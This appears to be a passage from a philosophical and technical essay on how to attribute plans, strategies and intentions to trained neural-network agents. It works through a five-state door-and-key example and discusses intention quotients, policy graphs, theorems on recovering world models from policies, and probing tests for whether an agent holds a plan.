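Another problem with a threshold is that the result depends on how we divide up the actions. If the agent had ten ways to kick the door and chose each with probability 0.03, it would kick the door 30% of the time, but a 5% threshold would leave out every kick.

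A threshold also doesn't account for repetition. Suppose the agent has lost its key, and at every step the network rattles the door (a7) with probability 0.97 and kicks it with probability 0.03. Without the kicks, this is a strong cyclic plan. If each rattle opens the door half the time, the network reaches p with probability 0.97. If a rattle works only one time in a hundred, the probability falls to 0.62, because the network often kicks the door before a rattle opens it. It is safer to limit the total probability of the histories we leave out, over as many steps and trials as the agent will face.

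The rare kicks may not be part of the plan. Agents that learn by trial and error have to try actions that do not look best, and *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that trained agents can retain traces of this exploration. In Müller's logic, such a kick would count as a departure from the plan. If the software always takes the action with the highest score, the kicks disappear even though the network is the same. The policy therefore depends on both the network and the rule that turns its scores into actions.

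Nobody can list the allowed actions moment by moment for a network that receives camera images. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reviews methods for proving, after training, that a network has a desired property. Some properties involve several steps or probabilities, and others concern a single decision, such as "whenever the key is in view, a2 scores higher than a5". Such proofs can help establish that an induced strategy is strong, but they don't show what the strategy is for.

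### What the strategy leaves out

Suppose two networks receive the current state and a marker that shows where p holds. In training, the marker always points to s4. One network learns to use the marker, while the other learns to ignore it. We then move p to s5.

| State | Both networks, p in s4 | Network that uses the marker, p in s5 | Network that ignores the marker, p in s5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | a6 | a1 |
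| s2 | a2 | a5 | a2 |
| s3 | a3 | a4 | a3 |

In the original tree, p always holds in s4, so the two networks have the same strategy and admit the same histories. If we added a first moment at which nature decides where p holds, the strategies would differ. But the larger tree would also leave something out, just as a patient's tree may not include the dentist's offer of an anaesthetic.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated small grids. Swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that its moves depend on where the goal is.

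When there was a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Keys usually matter in games, so training may have given the model a tendency to collect them. A strategy based only on grids without keys would not have included this tendency.

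The induced strategy also doesn't show whether a commitment persists. A network that uses the key in s2 may have selected that action in s1, or only after reaching s2. A network without memory can look committed just because it always takes the same action in the same state.

Finally, a network produces an output even for states that never came up in training. Suppose a1 happened to lead to s2 in every training run. If we put the network in s3, it might choose a3 with probability 0.6 and a4 with probability 0.4. The induced strategy includes these probabilities just as it includes the well-practised choice of the key, but they may only be a side effect of training on other states.

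We can't tell from a single output in an unfamiliar state whether the plan covers that state. If the network chooses actions that serve the goal p in most of the many states it never encountered, whatever guides its choices in familiar states probably guides them in the new ones too. If its choices in the new states are unrelated to p, we should treat those states as gaps in the plan.

### Whether a deterministic network has choices

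A network with fixed weights that always takes the highest-scoring action can do only one thing in a given situation. In stit logics, an agent has a real choice only where more than one history is still possible. If the tree contains only what can actually happen, a network that uses the key has only one choice cell in s2, and it is settled that the network will reach p. The network then does not see to it that F p under either dstit or istit, because both exclude whatever is settled.

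If the software draws a random number to decide between a2 and a5, two histories are possible, but the network doesn't control which one happens, so the draw is more like an outcome than an option.

Prior and Belnap read the tree as a picture of what is objectively open, and on that reading a deterministic network has no choices. On the other reading, the tree contains what a planner has to allow for, and the options at a moment are the actions that the environment would accept from any policy. We draw this tree first and add the policy afterwards, as Baral and Zhao did with their two transition relations. "The network could have kicked the door" then means that the environment would have accepted the kick and that another policy would have chosen it.

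This second reading is enough to compare policies and to ask whether an outcome depended on the network, but it doesn't show that the network was free to act differently in any sense that would make it blameworthy.

### Measuring intention from behaviour

To judge whether an agent intended an event, we can compare its policy with the policies that make the event most and least likely. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, define an intention quotient:

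intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

P is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and Pmin and Pmax are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a chosen set would give it. The denominator is the agent's "scope of agency". If this scope is small, the agent could hardly influence the event, so the quotient is poor evidence of intention.

Their example is a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient for the accident was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which met their thresholds for evidence of intention. In a comparison of three driving policies, the car's policy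 scored 0.86, another scored 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, and the third scored 0.14.

A high quotient doesn't show that the car was trying to hit anybody, because a car that only aimed to arrive quickly might drive in almost the same way. Similarly, the patient who wants a filling and the researcher who wants the pain both make pain as likely as they can, so both have a quotient of 1 for pain. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say the quotient is only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they don't know what the agent believes.

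The result also depends on which policies are used for comparison. Policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is near were excluded. In s2, an agent that kicks the door with probability 0.5 has a quotient of 0.5 for p. If we exclude policies that wait, kicking is the worst policy left and its quotient drops to 0.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build a policy graph using only observations of an agent. They use yes-or-no descriptions to sort the situations the agent meets into a manageable number of states, and count how often each action and next state follow. An observer then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup in the cooking game Overcooked. The strength of the agent's intention in a state is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire, and the observer ignores values below a chosen "commitment threshold".

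A policy graph can also show how the agent is likely to fulfil the desire. One algorithm picks the most promising step at each point and returns a single path, such as "take the soup, go right, go down, deliver it". Another samples many continuations and sorts them into successes and failures, which is closer to a contingent plan.

Applied to the goal p in the five-state domain, with even odds, the two measures give these values:

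| Situation | Strength of intention in a policy graph | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|
| in s2, uses the key (a2) | 1 | 1 |
| in s2, kicks the door (a5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| in s3, does a3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| in s3, does a4 | 0 | 0 |
| in s5 | 0 | undefined |

The policy-graph measure and the quotient disagree about an agent that does a3 in s3. The agent is doing the best it can, so its quotient is 1, but its chance of success is only 0.5. With a commitment threshold of 0.6, an agent that follows π1 would lose its intention on reaching s3. The sampling algorithm would then count every run through s3 as a failure, even if it ended in s4. The policy-graph measure is a forecast of success, and the quotient is a better measure of whether an agent is trying.

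*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a further correction by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. An agent that measures blocks badly can then be fully goal-directed in building a tower, even if its tower is not the best possible.

The observer's descriptions can also make an agent's behavior look random when it isn't. For example, an agent might always use the key when it has it and rattle the door otherwise. If the descriptions leave out whether the agent has the key, it will seem to choose between the two actions at random.

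### What a policy reveals about its world

Inducing a strategy requires a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can be recovered from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can observe it fully. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The five-state domain fails this last condition because nothing leads out of s4 or s5, but adding a reset action that leads back to s1 fixes this.

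The agent receives a goal as part of its input and responds deterministically. The basic goals require something to be true now, next or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of basic goals or a choice between several sequences. The length of a sequence is its depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

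In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely a1 is to lead from s1 to s2. We ask the agent to start with one of two actions, which serve only as signals, and then to do a1 in s1 ten times, resetting in between. The agent succeeds if it gives the first signal and at most r of the ten attempts lead to s2, or if it gives the second and more than r do. It can't influence the outcomes, so a capable agent will give the signal that is more likely to succeed.

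If the true probability is 0.7, "at most 6" has a probability of 0.35 and "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches from the second signal to the first when r goes from 6 to 7. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is around 0.7. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

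For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.075 if δ is 0.1 and at most 0.22 if δ is 0.9. So even an agent that usually fails reveals a good deal about the probabilities if its goals are deep enough. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step may reveal nothing about them.

The recovered model contains the possible outcomes of each action, so we can draw the tree and add the agent's policy for a given goal. However, as Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions.

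The theorem also takes the goal as given. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world. An agent that kicks the door may want p and believe that kicks always work, or it may want to reach s5 and believe that kicks never work.

The method is also weak on rare events. If a key snaps once in a thousand uses, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The method may therefore not show whether the agent allows for a snapped key, even though such rare events can decide whether a plan is robust.

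*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly or cannot fully observe their surroundings, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and still reach at least half the best probability of success while revealing nothing. The extended theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states and the agent can achieve them without noticing. The recovered tree may therefore contain distinctions that the agent can't see when it acts.

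Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption that one failure rate holds for all goals. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory cannot stay within any fixed failure rate δ below 1 as goals get deeper. Instead, they certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. This suits plans that depend on a few critical steps. But the algorithm in the main text takes the transition's true probability as an input and checks the agent's bets against it, so it can only confirm that an agent knows what we already know about the key.

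In these three theorems, the agent receives its goal as an explicit input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label that tells an agent which task or environment it faces. Any information the agent has about its situation must then be in its memory, where any lasting commitment would also have to be.

### Behaviour or internal state

On one view, a plan is whatever strategy best describes what an agent does. This view draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", according to which we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same idea in a measure of goal-directedness, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. By this measure, an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues that goal optimally.

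This view applies to networks whose activations we can't inspect, and it allows two networks with different mechanisms to have the same plan. It is also enough for an owner who only wants to know what a robot will do next.

But many descriptions can fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so searching looks no different from wandering. Even if there is cheese, the mouse's route may not show whether it wants cheese or any food.

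The problem is worse for language models, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both. If a system had beliefs whenever attributing them to it successfully predicted its behaviour, even a thermometer might have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) mentions this as a possible reason to require more than successful prediction. Behaviour can also fail to reveal a plan, as when the chess network found a winning line but played another move.

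On the rival view, a plan must be an internal state that causes the behaviour. This fits the idea of an intention as a commitment that guides later choices, because guiding is a causal process. It can also help explain mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct the language model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal, although some random moves would also have been right on the reconstructed grid.

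Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can represent the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against internal plans, because networks with very different weights can compute the same thing. Researchers who look for plans usually probe activations instead, and the Sokoban experiments show that this can work.

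Their other objection, that a goal may lie partly outside the agent, is harder to answer. For example, if a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow, nothing in the mouse represents cheese. The state that guides an agent can also be outside its network, such as in a plan that a language-model agent has written down.

An internal state that can be decoded may not guide the model's actions. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict a language model's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model had reasoned about the grid, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But a decoder given only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing. The researchers also patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The model's actions changed only when they patched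 all layers at once, and they leave open whether the decoded states cause its behaviour.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate strategies from intentions. We can tell which histories an agent leaves open just by knowing how it would behave in the relevant situations, but to show that it has an intention, we need to find a state that, when changed, changes the agent's later choices the way a change of plan would. That state can be anywhere and in any format.

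### Tests for a plan

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Cohen and Levesque in adding another role to those that Bratman gave to intentions: an agent that intends something keeps track of whether its attempts succeed. We could look for a state with these roles in a network with memory that has learned the five-state domain, including the marker for p.

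To test whether the network's plan is contingent, we would record its activations in s1 just before it does a1. We would then continue from that moment twice, once to s2 and once to s3, and train a separate probe for each outcome to predict the next action from the recorded activations. The domain would have to vary between runs, for example by swapping the effects of a3 and a4, or each probe could succeed by always giving the same answer. If we then changed only the activations that encode the response to s3, a network with a contingent plan should act differently in s3 but still use the key in s2.

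The change may have no effect after a1 because the network computes its response to s3 when it arrives there. But the expected response could still influence its first move. With even odds, a1 gives the network a 75% chance of reaching p if it will do a3 in s3, but only a 50% chance if it will do a4. Suppose we add an action in s1 that leads to p 60% of the time. The network should normally choose a1, but if we make it represent a4 as its response to s3, it should switch to the new action.

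To test for persistence, we could give the network two keys that work equally well. Once it settles on one, we would replace its memory with that of a copy that settled on the other. If the memory contains a commitment, the network should switch to the other key. It should also keep its choice if the alternative becomes slightly better, but abandon it if the chosen key breaks. If it keeps turning the key after the door has opened, it is following a habit.

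To test what the plan is for, we would first move the marker to s5. A network directed at p should switch to a6 in s1, a5 in s2 and a4 in s3. Then, with the marker back at s4, we would change only the activations that encode where p holds. If this one change produces all three switches, the same goal guides the network's choices on every branch. If each switch requires a separate change, the network has something closer to three unconnected rules.

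To distinguish the network's end from a side effect, we would have to separate things that always occurred together in training. If the door always creaked when it opened, we could give the network a silent door and see whether the network still opens it. But something else may also have happened every time the door opened, such as a light coming on in the next room, and this test cannot rule out that the light is the network's end.
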